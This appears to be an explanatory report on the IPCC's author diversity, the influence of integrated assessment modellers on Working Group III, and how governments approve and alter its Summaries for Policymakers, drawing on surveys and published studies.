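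The workload also affected authors unequally. Debra Roberts, the South African who co-chaired Working Group II in AR6, told Tandon that authors with the least support at home were the most likely to drop out as the cycle dragged on. The pandemic added to the inequality by moving the work online. Connors and colleagues asked Working Group I authors whether virtual working had any advantages. Of those who answered yes or no, 89% from developed countries said yes, compared with 66% from developing countries. The survey may well understate the problem, because people who had stopped contributing were unlikely to reply. Africans made up 9% of the group's authors but 3% of the survey's respondents.

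In September 2025 an IPCC expert meeting on diversity recommended making hybrid meetings the default, so that people who cannot travel, such as authors without a visa or a travel grant, can take part. But authors from developing countries were also more likely to say they wanted cross-group work and training for coordinating lead authors to take place in person. If northern authors attend in person and southern authors join over a poor connection, hybrid meetings could leave the southern authors with less influence than before.

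Most respondents to the gender survey had not experienced discrimination, and a majority thought the IPCC gave men and women equal opportunities, but women's experiences were much worse than men's. Some 39% of women and 5% of men said colleagues had ignored them because of their gender, 40% of women and 19% of men said someone else had taken credit for their ideas, and 8% of women and 0% of men said someone had sexually harassed them. According to *Survey of gender bias in the IPCC*, more than a third of respondents, men as well as women, thought men dominated the discussions and the writing. Pacific Standard's *Fixing Sexism at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* reported that in a separate survey by Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman, a third of respondents said childcare and family duties had kept them from taking part fully. One single parent described arriving at meetings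 already stressed. Standring adds that women from the South, and those whose first language isn't English, face even higher barriers.

Some AR6 authors have published harsher accounts. *Adverse Climate*, an essay by people who worked on the assessment, collects stories of authors from the South whose colleagues sidelined them, particularly in Working Group II. Caretta and Maharaj (2024), in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, also draw on their own time in AR6. Working Group II has the highest share of women, so greater diversity evidently doesn't guarantee better treatment. Because the writers chose which stories to tell, their accounts can't establish how common such treatment was. The accounts are more credible because Slade and colleagues, who helped run the process, describe some of the same problems, including individuals who dominated discussions.

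None of this research measures influence directly, for example by comparing how much of each author's draft survived into the published chapter. The surveys measure how authors felt about the process, which is weaker evidence, though whether they had trouble getting hold of papers is a matter of fact.

### Is there simply too little research capacity?

A common reply is that the IPCC can only choose from the researchers who exist. Izidine Pinto, a Mozambican author in Working Group I, told Tandon that African scientists are less likely to publish in highly regarded journals, and that the Bureau looks at publication records. Corbera accepts part of this argument. Much of the best academic training takes place in northern research centres, which Corbera thinks may be a structural problem the IPCC cannot fix.

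Ho-Lem, Kandlikar and Zerriffi (2011), in *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why*, counted authors in the first four assessments and found that more than 75% were from Europe and North America. About 45% of countries had never had an author, and all of these were outside Annex I, the UN climate convention's list of industrialised countries. The number of authors per country ranged from zero in many countries to hundreds in a few, so the researchers used a negative binomial regression, a statistical model suited to widely varying counts, to test what predicted it. Income per head, population, the level of tertiary education and whether a country was English-speaking all did.

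The effects of income and education support the argument about capacity. African countries even had more authors than their demographic and economic data would suggest, so the IPCC does not seem to have passed over Africans, given their countries' resources. South American and Asian countries had fewer than expected, and the small island states of Oceania were the worst represented. The effect of language is harder to explain by capacity. Outside Annex I, English-speaking countries had 2.5 times the participation of the others. Some of that gap may come from older academic ties with Britain and the United States, but it is also consistent with what authors say about the meetings.

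The nomination process also leaves out people who could do the work. Some countries nominate nobody, and Slade and colleagues report that others nominate no women. One African author in AR6 never heard back from the national focal point and got in through an observer organisation.

The IPCC has tried to widen participation since 1993, when its rules first required every chapter to have at least one lead author from a developing country and financial support for at least one. The trust fund now generally provides that support. Prabir Patra, an Indian scientist who works in Japan, told Tandon that the IPCC almost always pays some or all of the costs of southern participants. It is hard to say how much these measures explain the rise in southern authors, because research in several large developing countries grew over the same period. Standring attributes the rise to that growth, to lobbying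 by Brazil, China and India, and to the IPCC's own efforts to build capacity. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, who worked on three early assessments, used to joke that climate change was his hobby because he got no Brazilian money for it. Brazil has since become one of the ten countries with the most authors across all the reports.

There are fewer results from training. The IPCC spent the money from its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize on scholarships for doctoral students from developing countries, according to Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*, but it takes many years for a scholarship student to become an IPCC author. The Degrees Initiative, which funds scientists in the South, announced in *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025) that 14 of them would contribute to AR7. That is about 2% of the total, and some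 might have been chosen anyway. Training in how to run meetings has had mixed results. Working Group I's authors mostly appreciated it, but Connors and colleagues still received varied examples of behaviour that shut people out. For AR7 the IPCC hired the consultancy EY on a three-year contract, and the first session took place in December 2025.

A member of the IPCC's leadership or support staff told Standring and a colleague that selecting people without the strongest publication records may help them develop. But when an author cannot keep up, the rest of the team must do the missing work. Slade and colleagues report that Bureaus sometimes reappointed people who had contributed little before, either because they didn't know this or because they needed the regional balance. Another contributor thought the extra work was worthwhile, because half a dozen white European men could write a good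 report, but it would have "a fraction of the impact".

The capacity argument is weakest for authors the IPCC has already chosen. They have the expertise, but many lack journal access, a reliable internet connection or time away from their jobs. The trust fund pays for travel, but sometimes on routes so long that authors could not attend. Slade and colleagues want it to cover computers and software too, and point out that a year of broadband and the software for online meetings could often cost less than one flight. They also want the secretariat to give every author direct access to the literature. The 2025 expert meeting asked governments to reconsider who qualifies for the fund, including whether that should depend on citizenship or on where an author lives.

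## Do economists dominate the IPCC's work on cutting emissions?

The complaint about economists concerns Working Group III, which assesses ways to cut emissions. Economists were a minority of its authors in AR5, although economists and engineers together made up about half and held a larger share of the senior posts. The evidence better supports a narrower complaint about researchers who build computer models of the economy and the energy system. A few dozen of them have supplied a large part of the evidence in the group's reports, and many have also helped to write those reports.

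### What the authors studied

Corbera and three co-authors used CVs to trace where AR5's authors had trained and what they had studied. Economists and engineers made up 49% of the authors whose training the researchers could identify, and 58% of the 35 coordinating lead authors. Only three of the 35 had trained in another social science, and none in the humanities. The authors most central to the network of joint publications were all economists or engineers. Two of Corbera's co-authors, Hughes and Paterson, later surveyed the people who had worked on the report. Their paper, *Narrowing the climate field* (2017), quotes one respondent as saying that for anyone who was not from a very rich country, male or an economist, "it was very hard to get your word heard".

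David Victor, a political scientist who worked on the same report, gave a higher figure in *Embed the social sciences in climate policy* (2015), putting economists alone at nearly two thirds of the coordinating lead authors. The two counts must use different definitions of an economist. Victor may have classified people by the field they work in, since many who train as engineers go on to study the economics of energy.

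The imbalance dates back at least to the third assessment, published in 2001. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) cites two studies by Bjurström and Polk, which found that the assessment's references lacked political, ethical and cultural analysis. Bjurström and Polk called this a "physical and economic bias". No comparable count of authors' disciplines seems to exist for AR6 or AR7.

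Whether economists and engineers have too large a share also depends on the comparison. *A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) compared the research that the IPCC cites with the climate literature as a whole. It found that recent reports over-represented the social sciences and under-represented technical research on solutions, especially in agriculture and engineering. (Minx had been one of the editors of AR5's mitigation report.) Economics is a social science, so sociologists and anthropologists may still have been under-represented. The finding also suggests that the many engineers among the authors brought in less engineering research than one might expect, perhaps because many of them were modellers.

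### How modellers came to assess their own work

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that links the economy, energy, land and climate. Its users enter assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology, and usually set a limit on total carbon emissions. Most of these models then calculate the cheapest way to stay within the limit. The result is a scenario, which describes how much coal, wind power or forest each region would have in each decade. Working Group III compares hundreds of these scenarios, and the ranges it reports become some of the IPCC's best-known numbers.

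The IPCC used to produce its own scenarios. According to *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018), it decided in 2006 to leave this to the modellers, so that it would assess knowledge without producing it. But many of the same people continued to do both jobs.

AR5 shows how this happens. When Working Group III's authors first met, in July 2011, the people running the report asked each chapter team to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them with papers that journals would accept before the October 2013 deadline. One lead author objected that the IPCC should not skew research in this way. An author with a working model and a network of collaborators can meet such a deadline, but someone new to the field probably can't. The resulting papers go into the report, which the same author helps to write, and by the next selection that author has more publications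 and IPCC experience than most rivals.

The whole author team for the chapter on agriculture and forests, apart from its review editors, co-wrote an article on how much the land could contribute to cutting emissions without harming food security. For four of the 17 authors, it was their only work cited in the report.

Hughes and Paterson sent their survey to 275 authors and co-chairs and received 62 replies. They also identified a core group of 44 people, made up of the 20 most central authors in the co-authoring network and everyone with more than 15 papers cited in the report. Economics was the most common discipline in this group, with 17 members. Of the 44, 27 were European and 39 were men. Only 32% were new to the IPCC, compared with 73% of all AR5 authors. Among respondents from the core group, 67% had published work to fill gaps identified during AR5, and 92% were doing so for the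 next assessment. Both figures were 46% among other respondents.

These percentages are uncertain because less than a quarter of the authors replied, and the 67% and 92% could be based on as few as 12 people in the core group. People who publish a lot were also bound to be prominent in a group chosen partly by citations. Still, the publication records support the survey. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller who had been a lead author in the fourth assessment, had 73 publications cited in AR5, and 93% of them had appeared since the fourth assessment. A quarter of the writing team had no papers cited. The share was 49% among authors from the global South and 12% among those from the North.

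Many of the core group had links to one research centre, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. Only five of the report's 279 contributors worked there at the time, but 99 had worked there at some point or published with someone who had. The 99 included 34 of the core group and just over half of the people who wrote the Summary for Policymakers. IIASA coordinates large modelling projects, so one would expect its staff to have many co-authors. Such links might make a researcher known to the people who choose authors, but they don't show that anyone was chosen for that reason.

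None of this breaks IPCC rules, and the people who find a gap in the research are often the best qualified to fill it. But modellers on a chapter team must judge their own methods, and may have few colleagues who know the models well enough to challenge them.

Gusheva and colleagues examined all 33,585 references in Working Group III's six reports and found that about 10% were to work by people who use integrated assessment models. That was three to eight times these researchers' share of the literature on cutting emissions. The count includes everything they wrote, even work without a model, so the share for modelling work alone is probably somewhat lower. The field's influence appears to have peaked in AR5.

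| Research by users of integrated assessment models | AR5 | AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters where it made up more than 10% of references | over 60% | 20% |
| Researchers who wrote or co-wrote more than half of it | 21 | 23 |
| Share of those researchers who were also authors of the report | 76% | 83% |

The last row suggests that AR6 became more varied because other research grew faster than modelling, not because modellers were excluded. Modelling also remained more prominent in the summary than in the full report. The chapter that relied on it most heavily, one of 17 in AR6, received 19% of the summary's citations.

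### The dispute over carbon removal

Critics of AR5 objected to its reliance on burning plant matter for energy on a huge scale and burying the carbon, a technique called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). BECCS appeared in 101 of the 116 AR5 scenarios that kept warming below 2 °C. Chatham House, a British research institute, quotes the IPCC's warning that "currently no such plants have been built and tested at scale".

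The models rely on removing carbon late in the century partly because they give future costs less weight than present ones. Economists usually do this by dividing a cost that falls *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, paying $100 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years counts as a cost of about $9 today. Under a limit on total emissions, a tonne emitted now and removed later adds nothing to the total. The cheapest solution is therefore to put off any cut that costs more than $9 a tonne, provided that the removal technology works by then. With a lower discount rate, the same model would cut emissions earlier and rely less on removal. The choice of rate is partly an ethical one, because it determines how much of the work falls to later generations.

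BECCS reached the IPCC's main scenarios partly because policymakers wanted a very low emissions pathway. Beck and Mahony describe an expert meeting in September 2007 that planned the pathways for AR5. Each pathway had a target for the extra heat that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. The lowest candidates were 2.9 and 2.6. Only one modelling team had produced a pathway to 2.6, so it was hard to call that pathway representative of the literature, and the team itself doubted that it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and other participants argued that leaving it out would itself be "policy prescriptive", because governments would then never see that future assessed.

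A special committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations. Other modelling groups managed to reproduce it, but only by making BECCS central to their own versions. The committee warned that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be very hard to meet in practice, but still recommended the pathway. The pathway later served as evidence that the world could still keep warming below 2 °C, and that evidence informed the Paris Agreement.

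Beck and Mahony argue that the IPCC gave an untested technology political standing, and may have made it seem a better option than deep cuts in the near term. In their view, the IPCC tested whether the pathway was technically coherent but paid too little attention to whether societies would accept it. Growing fuel crops on that scale would affect land rights, food prices and water supplies, and social scientists outside economics could have helped assess these effects.

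Policymakers asked for a low pathway, and some scientists thought it would be wrong to withhold one. Very few scenarios meet the 2 °C limit with little or no carbon removal, and these cost substantially more. The episode therefore doesn't support the simplest version of the complaint, that economists imposed their preferred solution on everyone else. But the economic method made late removal look cheap, and AR5 did not explain this well. Masson-Delmotte, the Working Group I co-chair, has acknowledged that AR5 included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way".

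The IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019 examined the feasibility, costs and benefits of BECCS more critically. Even so, all four example pathways to 1.5 °C in the 2018 report included some form of carbon removal.

### The dispute over rich and poor regions

A second argument is about what the AR6 scenarios assume for developing countries. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C or 2 °C and divide the world into ten regions. In all of them, today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue until 2050.

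Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, report that in the strictest 1.5 °C scenarios, income per head in sub-Saharan Africa rises from about $3,000 in 2020 to $9,000 in 2050, measured in 2010 dollars. In North America it rises from $55,000 to $72,000. Whether inequality gets better or worse depends on how one measures it. The ratio of North American to sub-Saharan African income falls from 18 to eight, but the gap in dollars grows from $52,000 to $63,000.

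The energy figures are harder to defend. In a briefing paper with the same title as the 2024 article, Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri (2023) found that in the scenarios, the average North American would use six to eight times as much energy in 2050 as the average sub-Saharan African. That includes renewable energy, so the climate limit alone cannot explain the difference. In the strictest scenarios, 65% to 85% of the carbon removal before the world reaches net zero would take place in developing countries. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, published the briefing, which advises those countries' governments not to use the scenarios as a benchmark in negotiations.

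Kanitkar and Jayaraman trace these results to several features of the models. Energy use closely follows income in the models, so a region that starts poor and grows slowly also gets little energy. The models also minimize total cost, which places cuts wherever they are cheapest, whatever each region has emitted in the past. For example, if planting forests in Asia costs less than replacing gas in North America, the model selects the forests.

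They also object to Negishi weights. Economists generally assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a model that maximised the world's total welfare would move large sums from rich regions to poor ones. Many modellers prevent this by giving more weight to the welfare of richer regions. Under one common assumption, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with $5,000 as to someone with $50,000. The weights then multiply the richer person's welfare by ten, which cancels the difference. Kanitkar and Jayaraman argue that this freezes income inequality at existing levels, which seems too strong, since the ratio between the richest and poorest regions more than halves in their own figures. But the weights do rule out in advance narrowing the gap through large transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

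The choice of scenarios may have added to the problem. Modellers submitted 2,425 scenarios to the AR6 database, and the report's authors used 1,202 of them for the global analysis. To qualify, a scenario had to come from a formal model and run to 2100, which excluded work that shared out emissions fairly but stopped at 2050. Of the 556 scenarios that Kanitkar and colleagues studied, 49% came from two models, one German and one from IIASA. IIASA also ran the database. Only 6% came from a developing country, Brazil.

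The collection is not a random sample, so its median reflects who submitted the most scenarios. The IPCC's widely quoted figure, that emissions fall by 43% by 2030 in pathways to 1.5 °C, is such a median. The summary includes a caveat about these scenarios: "Most do not make explicit assumptions about global equity". Later that year, the UN climate conference in Egypt stated that limiting warming "requires" the projected cuts, but left out the caveat.

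### What the modellers say in reply

Modellers reply that the scenarios calculate where cuts are cheapest, and that critics treat this as a judgement about who should pay. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* describes the AR6 pathways as "agnostic" on who finances the cuts. A scenario with a solar plant in Kenya would look the same whether Kenya or a rich country paid for it.

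This is a fair reply in principle, but it depends on payments that may never come. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, 2026) puts the necessary transfers at a few hundred billion to several trillion dollars and acknowledges that they would face political opposition. Most of the essay's 23 authors work at IIASA, and several contributed to Working Group III, so their concessions carry some weight. They accept that modelling teams are still mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, that minimising costs can produce unfair results, and that their closeness to the field gives them blind spots.

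They also defend the models. Modellers can build in fairness rules or different carbon prices for each region if scenario designers ask for them. In the widely used "middle-of-the-road" storyline, income inequality already falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years, so the scenarios may be too optimistic about inequality. Users can also choose more carefully among existing results. For example, the European Union's scientific advisers on climate judged scenarios by international fairness as well as feasibility, and recommended deeper cuts for Europe than the median scenario contained.

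Kanitkar and Jayaraman have built alternative scenarios with the same total emissions as the IPCC's median scenarios, but in theirs rich countries cut faster and poor countries get more time. In another set of scenarios, which aims for similar energy use per person everywhere, Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039 for an even chance of holding warming to 1.7 °C. These scenarios show that a fairer division is arithmetically possible. Rich countries might not agree to it, but the scenarios that depend on BECCS rest on assumptions that are just as hard to guarantee.

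Other social scientists also produce less work in the form the IPCC needs. Modellers run the same experiment on a dozen models and report a range, whereas ten case studies of national climate politics may share no measure. Gusheva and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that no other field has brought its findings together for policymakers so systematically. Victor wants more social science in the reports but accepts part of this. *On climate, a call for more social science* (2015) quotes him as saying that "the intellectual paradigms across most of the social sciences are weak", which he attributes to the complexity of societies.

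AR6 made more room for other approaches. It added a chapter on demand and the social side of cutting emissions, which covers how people travel, eat and use energy at home. More chapters of this kind may partly explain why modelling's share of the references fell. Gusheva and colleagues think a more likely reason is that modelling has become a smaller part of the literature. If so, the IPCC's own changes explain only some of the fall.

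### Proposals for bringing in other disciplines

Victor called on the IPCC to overhaul its relations with social scientists. Sociologists, political scientists and anthropologists study how societies respond to environmental change, and Victor considers their work crucial to effective climate policy. Many of them have never worked on climate and may find the IPCC daunting. Victor complained that "insiders who move from assessment to assessment" dominate the process because they tolerate its many rounds of review and travel. He argued that the IPCC should make itself more attractive to newcomers and waste less of its volunteers' time.

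Less paperwork would probably help sociologists more than modellers, whose institutes often treat IPCC work as part of the job. But constantly bringing in newcomers also has a drawback, because Hughes and Paterson found that authors get much of their influence from experience. They want scholars from the global South to serve on several assessments so that those scholars can challenge the established group. The same reasoning applies to anthropologists or historians, because if they serve only once, the modellers will still know the process best.

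New authors would also have to work with the same scenarios unless the IPCC changed how it collects them. For AR7, Kanitkar and Jayaraman want it to accept scenarios that don't come from a model and to drop the selection rules that exclude parts of the literature. Some of those rules have a practical purpose, since authors can't estimate warming in 2100 from a scenario that ends in 2050. The IPCC could still assess the shorter scenarios separately and report what they imply for income, energy and the division of cuts between countries.

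## How do governments approve the summary, and what do they change?

Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers of an IPCC report line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no government maintains an objection to it. They do not rewrite the report's chapters. In the sessions that researchers have studied, governments mostly added words, and the authors checked the additions against the chapters. Governments have also removed findings that the chapters supported, usually ones that could have weakened their position in climate negotiations. It is less clear whether this process makes summaries milder or more alarming, because the one large study of that question does not separate the governments' changes from the authors'. Neither of the main AI bodies has adopted line-by-line government approval.

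### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Appendix A of the IPCC's rules defines three levels of endorsement.

| Procedure | What governments do | Which texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Every Summary for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section, about a page at a time | The longer part of the synthesis report, and overview chapters of guides to counting emissions |
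| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | The full reports of the Working Groups, and special reports |

The synthesis report combines the findings of the three Working Groups, and governments apply two of these procedures to it at one meeting. In Copenhagen in 2014, they approved its summary line by line and adopted the longer text section by section, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014).

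A Working Group's summary goes first to a session of that group, which every member government may attend. The Plenary must then accept the summary and can note disagreements, but it can't change the wording. The full report carries a notice on its cover that it was accepted by governments "but not approved in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters.

Authors may still change the chapters to fit the approved summary. Once governments have accepted a full report, the authors may make only minor edits and the changes needed to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. As a safeguard, approval is supposed to confirm that the summary already agrees with the facts in the chapters.

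### Inside an approval session

The co-chairs of a Working Group assemble the team that drafts the summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. They look for people who can explain findings to officials in confident English, according to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and observation of sessions. Governments comment on the draft in writing, and the team has about two weeks to revise it. Delegates may receive the new version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Co-chairs plan the timing carefully, because delegates can prepare more objections if they get the text early but complain that they had no time to read it if they get it late.

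A session normally lasts about five days. The text appears on a screen with the current passage in yellow, and the authors responsible for it join the co-chairs on the podium to explain the evidence. Delegates ask what terms mean and propose changes, and the chair presses them for exact wording. The authors then say whether each proposal fits the chapter and the research behind it. They can refuse wording that the chapter doesn't support, but governments can still remove even a well-supported sentence.

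The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes how governments approved AR6's synthesis report in Interlaken, Switzerland. India asked to delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide levels were higher than at any time in at least two million years, but nineteen governments objected and the sentence stayed. When Ecuador questioned the "high confidence" label on another finding, the IPCC's chair replied that the authors decide such labels. France proposed adding a figure tracing the path from emissions to warming. Fifteen governments supported the proposal, but Saudi Arabia, India and China did not, and the figure was left out.

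If delegates can't agree, the chair sends the passage to a smaller meeting. This may be an informal "huddle", sometimes in a corridor, or a scheduled "contact group" co-chaired by a developed and a developing country. There, the objecting governments and the authors look for wording that both can accept. Some delegates phone a minister for instructions or send home a photo of the proposed sentence. The full session must then agree to the result, and a government that missed the smaller meeting can reopen the argument.

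Saudi Arabia raised objections in Madrid in 1995, while governments were approving Working Group I's part of the second assessment. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper and pointed out that the Saudis could have raised them in the contact group. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation, answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". No other government would join the objection, and Saudi Arabia withdrew it rather than appear alone in a footnote. Under the consensus rule, a single government can hold up a sentence for hours, but it usually needs allies to keep it out of the summary.

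Governments differ greatly in their capacity to take part. Of the 177 countries that have attended the approval of at least one synthesis report, 104 typically sent one delegate, who cannot be in two contact groups at once. India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the European Union and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions when governments approved the three Working Group summaries of AR6. Long sessions make participation even less equal. The Interlaken session finished two days late, after many delegates from developing countries had left to catch their flights. One of the delegates who remained said, close to tears, that "the inclusive process is not happening".

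But approval gives poorer countries a chance to challenge a text written mostly by scientists from rich countries. About a third of the people who drafted the AR5 and AR6 summaries came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. In the second assessment, Working Group III's summary referred to estimates that put a higher monetary value on a human life in developed countries than in developing ones. Developing countries refused to accept this, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session. The authors had presented a value judgement as a technical one, and it is hard to see who in the process other than those governments would have stopped it.

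### What governments cut in Berlin

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the AR5 summary on cutting emissions. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many delegates worked on both. A central issue in the negotiations was how to divide countries into groups. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had set emission targets only for a list of industrialised countries. Rich countries wanted to replace this division, while several developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep it.

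The draft summary contained figures that grouped countries by region or by income. Kyoto set no targets for countries such as China or for the poorest countries, but grouping by income separates the two and shows how fast emissions have grown in the middle-income group. A negotiator could use such a figure to argue that middle-income countries should also accept targets.

Governments' written comments before the session had already shown how much they disagreed. One reviewer, whose country the IPCC did not publish, called it biased to say developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, because developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft emphasised the years from 2000 to 2010 and left out emissions per person. Both asked for facts available in the literature, but each choice of facts made a different group of countries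 look responsible.

A contact group discussed the problem for three days without resolving it. Governments then deleted the figures, along with all the related paragraphs and references to the relevant parts of the full report. *The Politics of Approval* counts four deleted figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three figures and ten panels. The opponents said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations. Governments also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. The chapters kept their analysis, so specialists could still find it, but few officials read the chapters.

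Several authors published their own accounts within months, and they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had drafted the section on cooperation, wrote a letter of complaint and posted it on his blog with the deleted text. He wrote that delegates, meeting in small groups behind closed doors, "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". He thought people who negotiate climate treaties had a conflict of interest when they approved a scientific summary, and suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers.

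The journal *Science* published three more responses that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi focused on the groupings in *Getting serious about categorizing countries*. Researchers could still publish an analysis of income groups if governments would not print one, and the articles in *Science* made the deleted figures public. In *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the Working Group, and Jan Minx compared authors to mapmakers and governments to navigators. In this view, authors should show where each route leads and which values it depends on, and governments should choose between the routes, so governments that delete part of the analysis are going beyond that role.

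Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue" in the negotiations. But in *Political implications of data presentation*, they wanted scientists and governments to keep producing the summaries together rather than shield them from politics. That would require authors to consider in advance how governments might read each figure.

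Another dispute in the same assessment supports Dubash and colleagues. In September 2013, Working Group I's draft summary included a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given level of warming. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, partly because it ignored other greenhouse gases, and governments reportedly approved it last. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC, found that the chapter's authors had heard about the opposition beforehand and had prepared their text to withstand it. The budget stayed in, and the passage on total emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

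Preparation may not have been enough in Berlin. The carbon budget had implications for every country, whereas the income groups could help decide which countries would get targets in a treaty due the following year. Stavins was probably right that no wording would have satisfied negotiators with so much at stake. Governments did approve most of the summary in the same session, so the dispute doesn't show that they should lose the right of approval. Geden (2025) also argues that approval is valuable partly for the discussions, and not only for the text they produce.

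### A sentence about solar power

Governments had a similar argument in Interlaken over paragraph A.4.2 of AR6's synthesis summary, which covered the cost of different ways to cut emissions. Denmark, the United Kingdom and others first asked to add how far the prices of solar power, wind power and batteries had fallen. Saudi Arabia wanted the paragraph to highlight carbon removal and other technologies that it called unavoidable.

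A contact group worked on the paragraph on the Saturday, after the meeting was due to end. That evening Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked for a sentence saying that solar and wind power now cost less than fossil fuels in many regions. Germany considered the sentence vital, but Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it.

The authors then proposed saying instead that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. India and Brazil complained that this sentence ignored the difficulties of switching and so favoured developed countries. Finland and Denmark still wanted the reference to cheap solar and wind power. The session approved the authors' sentence.

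EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from the Bulletin's account of the session that major emitters and fossil fuel producers had weakened the summary. In this paragraph of the summary, readers did lose a plain comparison between solar power and fossil fuels. But Denmark had proposed the comparison, and governments on both sides were trying to change the authors' text. The final paragraph also reports that unit costs fell between 2010 and 2019, by 85% for solar and 55% for wind, but readers have to look elsewhere for the comparison with fossil fuels.

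### Do summaries become milder or more severe?

Disputes like these attract attention because they are unusual. For a broader picture, Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of all eight AR4 and AR5 summaries. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. Text on topics governments cared about often grew the most. For example, in Working Group I's AR5 summary, a passage on the apparent slowdown in warming, which the press had already taken up, grew from 54 words to 128.

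Cuts were largest, relative to additions, in two of the eight summaries. The process removed 33 words from the Berlin summary for every 100 it added. It removed 47 per 100 added from Working Group II's 2007 summary, which also came out of a bitter session, and no more than 17 from any of the other six.

The researchers also examined all 886 changes to Working Group II's AR5 summary. Authors made about two thirds of them before the session began, in response to governments' written comments, mainly to improve clarity and scientific rigour. Changes during the session more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. This suggests that most changes that governments prompt are fairly harmless. But the team had helped to run that Working Group (one member, Christopher Field, was its co-chair), and it judged the purpose of each change itself. It also chose the summary it knew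 best, which had a calmer session than Berlin's. A study of the Berlin summary by outsiders might have been less reassuring.

In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) tested whether national interests predicted which governments commented on which parts of Working Group III's AR6 summary. The IPCC received 4,954 written comments on a 43-page draft, or about 115 a page. The researchers matched 4,347 of them, from 42 governments, to 40 parts of the text.

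Countries with more oil wealth per person commented more. The model predicts about three comments on each part of the text from a country like Spain, which has almost no oil, and nearly 13 from Saudi Arabia, although the Saudi estimate is very uncertain (between about 6 and 29). Countries with large farming sectors were also more likely to comment on passages about land use, and industrial countries on passages about capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground.

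Two comments on the same sentence show how such interests can conflict. According to the draft, industry would need carbon capture for its "remaining" emissions, meaning those left after other measures. Norway, a large oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete the reference to remaining emissions. Without it, the sentence would have suggested a wider use for the technology. Saint Lucia, a small island state, wanted a warning about the technology's drawbacks.

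Comments show how hard governments try to influence the text, but the study doesn't trace each one to the final version. Authors can reject comments, though Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that their decisions may be biased when a comment comes from their own country's government. Governments also want different changes. In the AR6 sessions, Saudi Arabia repeatedly tried to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions, so that they would apply only to fuels burned without carbon capture. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago often spoke in support of the authors and more urgent language.

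Scientists may also tone down their own findings before any government sees them. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared earlier predictions with what later happened. They found that scientists had underestimated some important effects of warming, particularly in Working Group I's reports, and they found fewer cases of overestimation. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that norms such as restraint and scepticism make scientists more afraid of overstating a danger than of understating it.

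A recent preprint, *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), suggests the opposite. It used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. Some pairs compared a Summary for Policymakers with the longer technical summary in the same report, and others compared news coverage with the Summary for Policymakers. At both stages the later text was more severe. Its numbers stayed within the IPCC's ranges, but it emphasised the upper end more. For example, if a technical summary gave a range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres for sea-level rise, a Summary for Policymakers that mentioned only "up to a metre" would be accurate but more severe.

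The average shift between the two summaries was small. Pielke reports in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the models scored severity from −2 to +2, and that the shift was 4% to 13% of the maximum score, depending on the assessment, or at most about a quarter of a point. Three language models from different companies found a shift in the same direction, so the result is less likely to come from the quirks of one model.

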